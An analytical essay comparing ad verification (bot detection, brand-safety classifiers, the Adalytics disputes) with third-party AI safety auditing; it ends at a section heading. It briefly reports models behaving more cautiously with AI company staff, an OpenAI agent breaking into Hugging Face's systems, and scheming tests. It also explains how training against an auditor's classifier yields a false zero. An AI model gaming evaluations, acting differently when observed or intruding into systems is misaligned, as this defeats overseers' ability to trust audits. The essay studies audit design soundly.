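# What the ad verification industry reveals about third-party AI safety auditing markets

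## Ad verification and AI auditing: who checks what for whom

Ad verification is the paid outside checking of online advertising. Firms called verifiers, such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS), tell advertisers whether their ads appeared where someone could see them, whether the viewer was a person or a program, and whether the surrounding content was acceptable. Their market is more than a decade old. AI auditing, in which outside organizations check the safety claims and practices of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models), is much newer. A commercial market for these audits is taking shape in 2026, before anyone has settled what a good audit consists of. Ad verification shows how one market for outside checking developed, with an accreditation body, disputed measurements, conflicts of interest and repeated blocking of ads on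 harmless news.

### One ad, from budget to screen

Suppose a shoe company wants to reach runners. It gives a budget to an advertising agency, which enters the order in a buying tool, software that holds instructions on audience, price and places to avoid. At this point, nobody has chosen the pages where the ad will appear. Later, a reader opens an article on a publisher's website, and while the page loads, the publisher puts the empty ad slot up for sale on an ad exchange. Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC*, a law firm's summary of an antitrust ruling, defines an exchange as a digital marketplace that runs auctions in real time and ranks the bids of many buying tools almost instantly. The shoe company's tool wins the auction, and the ad appears. Other slots are sold through an ad network, which pools space from many publishers and matches it with advertisers. In both cases, each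 display of an ad is called an impression, the unit that the industry buys, checks and bills.

The shoe company did not see the ad that the reader saw. It receives a count of impressions and a price, and it has no practical way to check for itself. The 4As, the US trade association of advertising agencies, describes a business that serves trillions of impressions a month. In a 2023 study by the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), according to the law firm Reed Smith, the average campaign ran on 44,000 websites and apps; the narrowest used 3,627 and the widest 222,534. ISBA, the British advertisers' association, found a similar average in 2020. For the first quarter of 2026, the ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) gives 32,998 domains and apps for the better-performing group of advertisers and 67,049 for the weaker one.

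In a separate ANA study that Reed Smith cites, 39% of advertisers did not track how many sites their ads ran on, and another 15% did not know whether they tracked it. Logs of individual impressions would provide some of this information, but an advertiser needs a contractual right to read them. According to a summary by the law firm Katten, the 2023 study blamed advertisers for signing contracts without that right. Only 21 advertisers took part in that study, all volunteers, and companies that volunteer for a transparency study probably watch their spending more closely than most.

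Buyers' inability to see quality distorts prices. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) reports that 45.1% of spending through automated auctions in the second quarter of 2026 bought decent impressions, meaning ones that were measurable, viewable and free of fraud, and that ran on sites with some purpose beyond showing ads. The weaker group of advertisers seemed to get the better deal, paying $6.55 per thousand impressions against the stronger group's $7.90. Per thousand decent impressions, though, the weaker group paid $13.80 and the stronger group $11.94. Fiducia supplies the technology behind the benchmark and gains if the gap looks large, but it is plausible that buyers who can see price but not quality will drift toward sellers who are cheaper because their quality is poor.

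Verifiers sell advertisers information they otherwise lack about where their ads ran, whether the ads were viewable, whether the traffic was human and what appeared beside the ads. In the industry, "brand safety" means keeping ads away from content that almost every advertiser would reject. According to the 4As, platforms and publishers provide the controls, agencies advise their clients, and verifiers produce third-party data that everyone can check the numbers against. Industry bodies write the standards and audit the measurements. The main one is the Media Rating Council (MRC), which accredits audience and advertising measurements in the United States.

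### The YouTube boycott of 2017

Brand safety became urgent for large advertisers in the spring of 2017. That February, an investigation by *The Times* of London found ads from dozens of major firms and from arms of the British government beside Islamic State videos and other offensive material (Fortune, 2017). The speakers whose videos carried the ads included David Duke, a former leader of the Ku Klux Klan, and Wagdy Ghoneim, a preacher whom Britain had banned from the country for inciting hatred (Tubefilter, *Google Apologizes For Ads Appearing Against Extremist YouTube Videos In U.K*, 2017).

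Advertisers began to leave in mid-March. *The Guardian* pulled its ads, and on March 17 the British government suspended its YouTube advertising and called Google's executives to a meeting at the Cabinet Office, according to Reuters (2017). Google apologized three days later. By then Marks & Spencer, HSBC, McDonald's and the BBC had stopped their ads, as Reuters' *Google Apologizes After YouTube Content Fiasco* (2017) reports. AT&T, Pepsi, Starbucks and other American companies followed within the week. MarTech's *Timeline* puts the boycott at more than 250 advertisers.

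In Google's first defense, *Improving our brand safety controls*, Harris (2017), the head of Google UK, wrote that ads ran against forbidden content "in a very small percentage of cases", on a service that took in 400 hours of new video every minute. That may well have been true, but only Google could calculate the percentage, and most advertisers had no means of testing it. Four days later, in *Expanded safeguards for advertisers*, Schindler (2017) promised on Google's behalf to extend video-level reporting to all advertisers in the coming months, which means that until then many buyers had no list of the videos their money had gone to.

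So Google brought in outside companies. *YouTube to offer third-party brand safety tools following revolt by marketers* (Communicate, 2017) reports that in early April Google said it would work with MRC-accredited vendors such as DoubleVerify and IAS on new brand-safety tools for YouTube. Two days after that report, Google announced a deal with the measurement company comScore for what both companies called independent verification. *Google inks brand safety accord with ComScore to provide third-party measurement* (Shields, 2017) places the deal directly in the wake of the scandal.

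The verification industry existed before the boycott. DoubleVerify, IAS and a third firm, Moat, already had measurement tools connected to YouTube, and in February YouTube had started an MRC audit of the data they collected there. The verifiers were on the platform while the ads were running beside extremist videos, but a newspaper exposed the problem. Judging by the new tools that Google had to promise in April, the verifiers lacked a good way to check what the videos contained. The boycott gave them a reason to build one and customers who would pay for it. It also set a pattern in which the company under scrutiny decided which outsiders could check it, and how.

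### Who tests frontier AI models

AI developers face a similar demand for outside checks, and several kinds of organization compete to supply them. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began giving a METR team access close to that of its own employees, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Transluce, another nonprofit, studies how models behave. In August it reported that frontier models act somewhat differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, and somewhat more cautiously with the staff of AI companies. The average effect was small, but it complicates testing.

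Private firms do this work too. Anthropic also uses the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator, and the defense and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend), began under a nonprofit sponsor. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, saying that demand for its evaluations was growing faster than a nonprofit could serve (Apollo Research, 2026). It has taken money from investors and set up a product team that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and it wants its first customers to be companies at the frontier of building or using such agents. Apollo could therefore end up evaluating a developer and selling it monitoring tools at the same time.

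Governments run their own testing bodies, notably the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, credit both with finding safety problems in unreleased models that the developers fixed before launch. They doubt that governments can do most of the auditing, since most struggle to hire and retain the necessary experts and to keep pace with the industry. They would prefer private auditors supervised by public authorities. Some of these researchers work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain from this arrangement.

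The field is small and its members know one another, which has become a political problem. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading AI companies. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but the critics are concerned about personal ties, such as staff who move between a developer and its evaluator. AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been close-knit and that people who have built frontier models are well placed to test them.

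### An evaluation and an audit

These organizations have mostly done evaluations so far. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might give a model a series of virology problems and score the answers. An audit examines the company as well as the model. An auditor would ask whether the developer ran that virology test on the version it released, whether the safeguard it describes in public exists in the product, and who in the company could overrule the safety team.

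Brundage and colleagues defined the relevant terms in January 2026. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analyzing the properties of a model, a system or the organization that runs it, so it covers more than model testing. Assessment includes both. Frontier AI auditing is a demanding kind of assessment that combines "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims" with evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information", which excludes most current outside testing. The definition doesn't specify how thorough an audit must be, so the paper adds four assurance levels. These range from the lowest, where the auditor takes much of what the company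 provides on trust, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

The paper says that frontier AI auditing, by this definition, did not exist at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access to a model as any paying customer, and developers' published reports sometimes mentioned outside testers without naming them. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models came closest to being an exception. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest level.

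The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, makes a similar distinction. Its report on third-party assessments lists three uses for outsiders: to confirm the developer's own tests, to try the model with different methods, and to supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The report explicitly excludes auditing. The third use is hardly a check, since an outside biologist who helps design a developer's test is a contractor. A statement that "third parties assessed the model" could refer to any of the three.

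Whether it is enough to evaluate the finished model is now disputed. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that it is not, citing an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The cause arose much earlier in development, so according to Apollo, no test of the final version could have caught it. Apollo proposes embedding evaluators in the developer with the same access as employees. Apollo would be well placed to sell this service, but its point about timing holds regardless.

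Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much the same that month, and Anthropic has since signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Lawmakers are also active. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal legislation as well as executive and industry plans. But Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

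### What the two markets have in common

The shoe company cannot see the pages its ads ran on, and a hospital that licenses an AI model cannot see which safety tests the developer ran or how it responded to bad results. The public cannot see this either, though it bears part of the risk without buying anything. Publishing everything would not be a good solution. Anthropic says that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to evaluators and has them report their conclusions. In both cases, a third party observes what the people relying on it cannot see for themselves.

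They also have trouble judging whether the observation is any good. An advertiser who doubts a verifier's report needs the impression logs, and may have no right to them. Someone who doubts an AI audit needs the confidential documents and the skill to read them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. If he is right, whoever reviews the auditors needs a comparable team, and the Frontier Model Forum says the field has few qualified organizations. Brundage and colleagues propose a dedicated "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies.

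The pricing problem may carry over too. Brundage and colleagues expect that without credible audits, careful developers will pay for safety work while careless ones make the same claims and spend less. Roughly the same thing happened to the advertisers who paid $6.55.

Ad verification and AI auditing differ in whom the checker serves. An advertiser can hire a verifier to check what it has bought from someone else. A frontier developer usually invites the evaluator in and sets the terms, and the people who most need the results are not party to the agreement. YouTube in 2017 falls between the two, because the checks were meant for advertisers but Google controlled the verifiers' access.

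Brundage and colleagues look for lessons in food and product safety, aviation and other safety-critical engineering, penetration testing (hiring people to break into one's own computer systems) and financial auditing. They do not include ad verification, which belongs on the list because it is commercial, largely voluntary, and aimed at a digital product that changes hourly. But it is a single market, and in a typical failure an advertiser loses some money or is embarrassed. Its history can suggest hypotheses about where AI auditing will go wrong, but each needs evidence from AI auditing itself before anyone writes it into a law or a contract.

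## How an advertisement is checked

A verifier runs pre-bid checks before the shoe company's buying tool offers money for an ad slot, and post-bid checks after the ad reaches the page. It can use the same classifier, the software that sorts pages by content, for both. This is efficient, but it makes the final report much harder to interpret.

### Labeling the page

A program called a crawler fetches web pages, and the classifier gives each one a label. In Google's buying tool, Display & Video 360, the labels that IAS supplies cover adult content, alcohol, illegal downloads, drugs, hate speech, offensive language and violence, and also carry a level of risk. Google's *About Integral Ad Science's media quality verification* describes "high risk" content as graphic or moderately offensive but legal, and gives alcohol, tobacco and swimsuits as examples of "moderate risk", which most brands accept.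 Advertisers accept different levels of risk, so a page on beer can pass for a brewery and fail for a maker of baby food. The industry calls matching ads to the level each advertiser accepts "brand suitability".

The classifier often analyzes only part of what a reader would see. *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations* (Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the basic service the MRC accredits, the software crawls text and keywords but leaves out images, video and sound. A gruesome photograph with a neutral caption could therefore get through. In 2018 the MRC added a stricter standard that covers pictures and sound on individual pages, but by October 2025 few firms had volunteered for an audit against it, and even fewer had passed.

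Labels can also be too broad or too old. A verifier that has not classified a new article may "roll up" the page, giving it the label of the whole site. Each label has a "time to live", a period during which the verifier relies on it without rechecking the page. A live blog on a football final could turn into coverage of a crush in the stands before its label expires. The Media Rating Council (MRC) requires the firms it accredits for the basic service to disclose these practices and how often they crawl. Coverage also varies by language. When the MRC renewed DoubleVerify's accreditation in April, it added Hebrew, Telugu and three other languages only at the level of a whole site or app (Media Rating Council, 2026).

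### Looking up the label during the auction

The auction for the slot ends almost instantly, leaving no time to classify the page, so the buying tool uses the page's address to look up its stored label. If the page is labeled as violent and the shoe company has excluded violence, the tool does not bid. The company may also use a keyword blocklist, which rules out any page containing a listed word.

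With IAS's filter switched on, Display & Video 360 does not bid on a page that has no label yet. It sends the page's address to IAS, which typically returns a label within 24 hours, according to Google. Until the label arrives, an advertiser that wanted to avoid only alcohol also avoids every new page. News publishers probably account for most of the lost ad revenue, because a news story can get most of its readers on its first day. With rolling up, a new page can earn money at once, but nobody has checked it. Some pages never get a label. IAS calls an impression "unrateable" when, for example, the seller hides the page's address or passes on only the address of an ad network.

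Pre-bid traffic checks are forecasts, because the tool has to decide before the ad appears and anyone can observe how the visitor responds. According to Google's *Brand safety targeting*, DoubleVerify's fraud setting selects slots by their "historical percentage of fraud and invalid traffic". It can therefore let through a bot on a site with a clean history or exclude a real person on a site with a bad one.

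### What the script reports

If the tool wins the auction, the ad arrives with a script from the verifier, a small program that runs in the reader's browser. Unless the advertiser has turned on blocking, the ad runs and the script only reports. With blocking on, the verifier can still keep the ad off an unsuitable page. In a video slot, for instance, DoubleVerify (2025) describes sending back an empty response so that nothing plays. By then the advertiser has already bought the slot, which is one reason why, according to DoubleVerify's *Global Insights Report 2021* (2021), more advertisers were turning to pre-bid controls.

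The report covers viewability, invalid traffic and the category of the page. A display ad usually counts as viewable if at least half of it was on screen for at least one second. An ad can meet this standard without anyone looking at it. If the script cannot measure viewability, the verifier records the impression as "undetermined". The page category can come from the same stored labels that the buying tool used a moment earlier. On some platforms the verifier has to rely on the seller's data. For example, DoubleVerify's viewability figures for YouTube come from measurements that Google supplies.

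### Declared and disguised bots

Invalid traffic means impressions or clicks that do not come from a real person, though the Media Rating Council (MRC) also includes clicks from people who are paid to click. The MRC's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) divides invalid traffic into two kinds. Verifiers can find "general" invalid traffic with lists and fixed rules, and every accredited firm must remove it. Finding "sophisticated" invalid traffic takes advanced analysis, evidence from several sources or a lot of human work. The MRC encourages firms to look for it but does not require all of them to.

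A declared bot identifies itself in its user agent, a line of text that browsers and bots send with each request to a website to name their software and device. The crawler of HTTP Archive, a web-archiving project, sends a user agent that describes Chrome on an Android phone but ends with the marker PTST. Verifiers compare user agents with an industry list made up of two text files, one of genuine browsers and one of robots, according to ABC UK, which helps to produce it. The online advertising industry's trade body, the IAB (2016), calls for a "dual pass": a user agent must match an entry in the browser file and none in the robot file. HTTP Archive's crawler passes the first check but fails the second, because PTST marks a known bot. A verifier that used only the robot file would let through any program not yet listed. The dual pass stops such a program unless it copies a real browser's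 user agent.

Verifiers also check IP addresses, the numerical addresses of internet connections. The MRC requires them to filter invalid traffic from the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, since people rarely browse the web from a data center. Verifiers have to maintain exceptions for those who do, such as staff whose employer routes their traffic through one. Not every buying tool can apply these lists before the sale. Some cannot look up a user agent. DoubleVerify says it can still use other signals in those cases, and that it removes any remaining bot impressions from the billable count afterward.

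URLScan, a tool security researchers use to examine websites, shows why lists are not enough. It uses a "headless" browser, which loads pages, runs scripts and triggers ads like any other browser but has no window. By default, its user agent is that of the latest Chrome, which millions of people use, so the industry list cannot catch it. In its reply to a report by the research firm Adalytics on ads served to bots, DoubleVerify discussed URLScan and said its own detection of this kind of traffic combines hundreds of signals.

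The MRC's standards suggest what some of those signals are. *2024 IVT Interim Updates* (Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli, 2024) lists the speed and repetition of requests, the intervals between them, missing data, and details that contradict the browser named in the user agent. For example, a device might identify itself as a phone but open a page every 30 seconds, all night, from a server in a data center. Together these details make it unlikely that the visitor is a person, though no single one proves that it is a bot.

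The verifier therefore has to make a judgment, and the categories are not clearly separated. DoubleVerify classes headless browsers as general invalid traffic when their use is benign and as sophisticated invalid traffic when they are evasive, and it has put URLScan's visits in both categories. David Gunzerath of the MRC told AdExchanger that general cases are black and white, but that verifiers "might make those judgments somewhat differently" in sophisticated ones. An advertiser that changes verifiers may see its fraud rate change even if its traffic stays the same.

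AI is making it harder to judge which impressions are valid. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists the growth of AI crawlers, both declared and disguised, as a risk. The old definition also doesn't settle whether an impression is valid if an AI agent loaded the page while doing a task for a real person, which the guidance lists as a gray area.

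### What the violation rate counts

Verifiers summarize a campaign with a violation rate, which is flagged impressions divided by measured impressions. If a verifier measures a million impressions and flags 40,000, the rate is 4%.

An ad can be flagged without having run beside anything bad. DoubleVerify's *Global Insights Report 2023* (2023) counts any impression that fails the client's own settings as a violation, whether the ad was delivered or blocked. It has a separate incident rate for the delivered ones and a block rate for the blocked ones. A campaign with a violation rate of 4% may therefore have shown all of those ads or none of them. The rate also depends on how strict the client is. If the shoe company adds alcohol to its exclusions, its violation rate can rise while its ads run on the same pages. Being new can also count against a site, since the Media Rating Council lists "New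 Site Blocks" among DoubleVerify's brand suitability measurements.

Measured impressions exclude those that the verifier could not judge. For invalid traffic, the MRC requires verifiers to report a "decision rate", the share of impressions they could judge, but only to vetted users of their data, since wider disclosure could show fraudsters where detection is weak. In the MRC's own example, a campaign has 100 impressions. The verifier gets full information on 80 of them and enough partial information to decide on another 5, so its decision rate is 85%. The other 15 are unknown, and the verifier must leave them out of its rates. If it finds that 2 of the 85 came from bots, it reports 2.4% invalid traffic, but the true figure would be 17% if all 15 unknown impressions also came from bots.

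The unknown impressions are unlikely to be a random sample. Some come from people whose browsers hide their IP address or shorten their user agent for privacy, and others from fraudsters who suppress the same signals. The 2024 update by Ivie and colleagues tells verifiers to separate these groups where they can and to count known evasion as invalid.

All this makes trends hard to interpret. DoubleVerify's suitability violation rate for North America fell from 5.4% in 2023 to 4.6% in 2024 and 4.1% in 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). Ads may have moved to better pages, but the rate would also fall if clients loosened their settings. And because DoubleVerify takes these figures from post-bid data, the rate would fall if more clients filtered pages before purchase.

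### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate classifier can produce a misleading rate when unsafe pages are rare. In an illustrative case, the shoe company's campaign has 100 million possible impressions, of which 0.1%, or 100,000, are on unsafe pages. The classifier catches 80% of the unsafe impressions and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones.

| Illustrative campaign | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
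|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe impressions | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Safe impressions | 999,000 | 98,901,000 | 99,900,000 |
| Total | 1,079,000 | 98,921,000 | 100,000,000 |

The classifier catches 80,000 unsafe impressions and misses 20,000. It also raises 999,000 false alarms, because it wrongly flags 1% of the 99.9 million safe impressions. Only about 7% of its flags are correct. The measured violation rate is 1.08%, nearly eleven times the true share of unsafe impressions.

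Catching more of the unsafe pages would hardly make the classifier's flags more accurate. Even if it caught all 100,000 unsafe impressions, only about 9% of its flags would be right. For half of them to be right, it would have to cut its false alarms from 1% of safe impressions to about 0.08%. A verifier that advertises only how much unsafe content it catches therefore leaves out its false alarm rate, which matters more to publishers because most of the flags fall on their harmless pages.

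### Filtering and measuring with one classifier

Suppose that the shoe company uses this classifier before purchase. The buying tool refuses all 1,079,000 flagged impressions and buys the remaining 98,921,000. After the ads run, the verifier measures the campaign with the same classifier and the same labels. It flags nothing, because the company bought only impressions that the classifier had passed. The report shows a violation rate of zero, even though 20,000 ads ran on unsafe pages.

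The filter cut the unsafe share from 0.1% to about 0.02%, but it also blocked almost a million harmless impressions. The measured number of unsafe impressions would still be zero if the filter were much worse. A classifier that caught only 10% of unsafe impressions would let 90,000 through, and would again find none when used to check its own results. Adalytics' *“AI” brand safety technology* reports that one brand's agency, buying platform and verifier told it that its campaigns were 100% brand safe while its ads were running on sexually explicit pages.

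Real reports rarely show zero violations, because pages change between the lookup and the measurement, and an advertiser may set its pre-bid and post-bid controls differently. The violations that remain mostly reflect how often the second check disagreed with the first. An advertiser can learn little from them about the pages that both checks got wrong.

This affects how to read the figures verifiers publish about their own products. PPC Land reports that in DoubleVerify's 2025 data, campaigns with the firm's protections had a suitability violation rate of 4.8%, against 13.8% for campaigns without them. DoubleVerify supplies the protection and also decides what counts as a violation, so some of that gap would appear even if its classifier were poor. The comparison is somewhat less circular than the shoe company's report, because the protected group can include campaigns that only block ads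 after purchase, and a block still counts as a violation. DoubleVerify also cautions that its figures leave out violations it prevented before purchase, so they may understate its protection. But the two rates don't measure how many unsafe pages the classifier missed in either group.

Hiring a second verifier to do the measurement helps less than one might hope. Suppose its classifier has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated. It finds 16,000 of the 20,000 unsafe impressions but adds about 989,000 false alarms, for a violation rate of 1.02%. The unfiltered campaign's rate was 1.08%, so the rate has barely changed even though the number of unsafe impressions has fallen by four-fifths. In practice the second classifier would probably find fewer than 16,000, because two programs that read only text will both miss the gruesome photograph.

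A better check is to have people review a random sample of the pages the classifier passed. This is slow when unsafe pages are rare. At a rate of 0.02%, a sample of 10,000 impressions would contain about two unsafe ones, and roughly one such sample in eight would contain none. Still, it is the only check described here that can tell a good filter from a bad one. The Media Rating Council advises buyers to ask what a verifier's model uses as its basis of "truth" and whether people help validate it. If the basis is another model's labels, the buyer learns little about the errors the two models share.

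### The same false zero in AI testing

An AI evaluation often produces a rate too. An evaluator might send a model 1,000 requests for dangerous help, run a classifier over the answers and report the share that it flags. But the evaluator also chooses the requests. The shoe company's impressions came from pages where its ads could run, whereas nobody can say which 1,000 requests represent everything that users will ask. A model that refuses every blunt request for a poison recipe might answer one in ten when the user claims to be writing a novel, so it could score anywhere from 0% to 10% depending on the mix of requests.

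A developer can also produce a zero like the shoe company's. Suppose an unmodified model gives 100 harmful answers on the test and the auditor's classifier recognizes 80 of them. If the developer gets access to the classifier and trains the model until nothing is flagged, the score falls to zero. At best, the 20 harmful answers that the classifier missed remain. There could be more, because the training rewards any answer the classifier doesn't flag, including harmful ones in unfamiliar wording. Most web pages stay the same when a filter rejects them, but training changes the model and may make it give more of the harmful answers that the classifier misses.

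Even if the developer does not intend to cheat, when its product already screens answers with a safety classifier and an auditor uses the same classifier to grade them, the measured rate of unsafe answers will be close to zero from the first day. The MRC faces a similar problem with fraudsters, who would adapt if they learned how verifiers detect them. It tells verifiers to protect their techniques from reverse engineering and to report sophisticated invalid traffic to buyers as a campaign total, so that the details do not reveal the method. An AI auditor could likewise keep its classifier and some of its test requests secret from the developer, and have people read a random sample of the answers that the classifier passed.

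## Disputes over whether the checks work

To test a verifier, an outsider needs pages or visitors whose true nature is already known. In 2016 the fraud researcher Shailin Dhar acquired a website, filled it with stolen articles, installed code from several verifiers and paid a supplier to send bots. Any bot that a verifier passed as human was a mistake. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, which recounts the experiment, cites one account in which a well-known verifier caught 14% of the bots and another in which IAS caught 17%. The supplier told Dhar that IAS had been lucky and usually caught about 5%. The test used one website and one supplier a decade ago, so its results are weak evidence about today's verifiers. It is still useful because Dhar knew what his visitors were, while most later critics of the industry have had to infer much more.

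### Ads on explicit and racist pages

Adalytics sells advertisers its own analysis of where their ads ran, so it competes with the verifiers it criticizes. Its August 2024 report began with a brand whose suppliers had told it that its campaigns were 100% safe. Adalytics asked marketers at several large companies which web pages in a collection they would consider unsafe for their brands. It then looked for ads on those pages, partly in URLScan's public archive. Most of the pages it cites came from Fandom, which hosts encyclopedias written by fans of films and games. One page's title called for lynching Black people, and others were racial slurs or named sexual acts with animals. Hundreds of major brands had ads on pages like these.

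Some of the ads contained what looked like billing records. An IKEA ad on the lynching page included "charge-maxDoubleVerifyBrandSafety", which suggests that IKEA was paying for DoubleVerify's brand safety filter. Adalytics could also read IAS's ratings of many pages, because the tool that IAS sells to publishers sends the reader's browser a risk level for each of seven categories. A page titled "Child pornography" got "veryLow" in all seven, and so did a page whose title was a racial slur in ornamental letters. The tool was running, since it rated another sexually explicit page "high" for adult content. It gave the same rating to a CNN article about a space capsule. An article on pumpkin spice lattes got "medium" for alcohol, and the front page of *The Washington Post* got "medium" for violence at least once in ten of the twelve months to March 2024.

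Both verifiers replied that Adalytics had misread the code. According to *An Update for Customers and Partners Following a Recent Adalytics Report*, by Integral Ad Science (IAS), almost all the IAS code in the screenshots belonged to its tools for publishers, so it did not show that an advertiser had bought protection. An advertiser that had bought it might have chosen only to monitor its ads, or might have put the site on a list of approved publishers. DoubleVerify's *Upholding Accuracy* (2024) made similar points and added that one advertiser named in the report monitored most of its campaigns without blocking anything. DoubleVerify called the results "entirely manufactured" because the researcher had searched for racist terms, and said it had accurately classified all the content it was shown.

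The objection about settings is a good one, because Adalytics could not see what any advertiser had switched on. It accepted that permissive settings might explain some placements, but doubted that they explained hundreds of brands. The objection about publisher code is weaker, because a "veryLow" rating is IAS's judgment of the page whichever customer asked for it. IAS did not explain in its statement how the page on child pornography got that rating. IAS took more criticism than DoubleVerify partly because outsiders could see more of its work. DoubleVerify does not put its ratings in the page code, as AdExchanger's *Adalytics Report Challenges Verifiers And Pubs That Claim 100% Brand-Safe Media* points out, so its claim of accuracy is harder to assess.

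The placements were real. AdExchanger's journalists loaded some of the pages and saw ads for organic milk and packaged lunches. But executives at DoubleVerify and Fandom told them that the vast majority of ads on Fandom did not run beside such content, and Adalytics said that its convenience sample could not show how common the problem was. A list of every page each campaign had run on, with the verifier's label for each, would have done much to answer that question. Several media buyers told Adalytics that their verifiers did not supply one. Campaign Asia reported that Arielle Garcia of the watchdog group Check My Ads urged advertisers to demand it.

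Six months later, the same gap made a much more serious allegation harder to assess. In February 2025, Adalytics reported that ads for major brands had run on sites linked to child sexual abuse material. Integral Ad Science (IAS) said the same day that it was treating the matter with "the highest level of urgency" (*IAS's Response to the Adalytics Report*, 2025). According to MediaPost's *MRC Rebuts Sensational 'Fraud' Report*, the advertisers who worked with Adalytics could not find out how many of their ads had appeared beside such material because their suppliers did not give them page addresses.

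### Ads served to bots

For its March 2025 report, Adalytics avoided arguments about what counts as unsafe by studying ads served to known bots. The data came from three crawlers, run by HTTP Archive, URLScan and an anonymous commercial operator. Together they visited more than two million websites over more than seven years and recorded the ads each page served them. The ads came from thousands of advertisers, including Procter & Gamble, the US Navy and the federal health insurance site healthcare.gov.

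IAS's publisher tool again gave the most precise results, because it marks each visit in the page code as human or not. It passed 17% of visits by declared bots as human, although the industry's list had included these bots since 2013. It also passed 77% of visits by URLScan, which disguises itself. It marked some visits as both human and bot. Detecting disguised bots is hard, but missing the declared ones is difficult to excuse, since looking up the user agent would have been enough. A former IAS employee told AdExchanger's *Adalytics* that the company ran its detection code on only half of impressions, which is one possible explanation.

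Bots sometimes received ads even after a verification tool had detected them. When the URLScan bot visited a blog called Quiltville in February 2023, IAS's tool flagged the visit as invalid, but the page still served an ad for the Grand Ole Opry. Code in the ad suggested that the advertiser was using an IAS filter against suspicious traffic.

The report's most serious claim is that advertisers paid for ads served to bots. Adalytics says its clients' logs and invoices suggested this, but those documents are confidential, and Adalytics says the results section uses only public data. Readers can therefore confirm that bots received the ads, but not that anyone was charged for them.

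### DoubleVerify's defense

DoubleVerify responded within hours. Its *Statement on Adalytics’ GIVT Report* (2025) said that the company had correctly identified the bot in every example it saw before publication, and complained that it had never received the full report. Ten days later the company published a long rebuttal, which mainly argued that an ad can reach a bot without any failure of verification, because DoubleVerify removes the impression from the billable count after the ad has run, as industry standards require. Filtering before purchase is a separate product, which advertisers can switch off.

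The rebuttal covers all 115 examples of alleged bot impressions in the report. In 62 of them, DoubleVerify found none of its code, so it had not been measuring those ads. Another 10 included impressions too old for its records. It matched the remaining 43 to its data and found that it had invalidated the impressions in every case, nearly 80% of the time under its category for headless browsers. DoubleVerify says that in the 27 examples from 2024, either filtering before purchase was off or the ads belonged to tests.

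DoubleVerify also says that phrases such as "charge-allDoubleVerifyBotAvoidance" come from the buying tool's code, not its own. In at least one case, the phrase appeared even though the advertiser had neither switched on the filter nor paid for it. This weakens both Adalytics reports, because the evidence about IKEA in 2024 was the same type of phrase.

Another complaint concerns the word "declared", which Adalytics used prominently. More than 90% of the printed examples came from URLScan's undeclared crawler. AdExchanger at first described the crawler as declared and had to publish a correction. But the 90% figure covers only the examples Adalytics chose to print. Its data also include HTTP Archive's declared crawls, which cover tens of millions of pages, so the complaint applies more to how Adalytics presented its finding than to the finding itself.

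DoubleVerify says known bots account for less than 1% of impressions bought through automated auctions, and less than 0.03% when its filter is on. After the report appeared, the company tested the detection it runs after ads are served and found that this detection caught all traffic from known bots and known data centers.

These figures may be right, but DoubleVerify produced all of them. It matched the 43 examples to its records and graded the results, and it has not published the records. Even if an outsider had drawn the 43 at random and confirmed every one, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. A publisher who asked not to be named told AdExchanger that DoubleVerify's tool for publishers had passed 21% of URLScan's visits to its sites as human. Both results can be true, because they concern different products, but a customer who hears only about the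 43 examples would get too favorable an impression.

The defense also doesn't account for all the money. Three buyers told AdExchanger that they pay a fee for filtering before purchase whether or not they later get credit for the bots, and some advertisers spend millions of dollars a year on it. DoubleVerify answers that the same product also screens out disguised bots and unsuitable pages. A verifier's corrected count reduces the cost of the ads themselves only if someone applies it to the invoice, and one buyer doubted how accurately this happens. Google said it was "quite likely" that its systems had caught the bots before billing, and that it sometimes lets an ad run to avoid alerting a fraudster. Neither company published invoices. DoubleVerify has sued Adalytics over the report, and a federal judge has allowed its claims of defamation and false advertising to proceed, according to MediaPost.

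### The Media Rating Council's analysis

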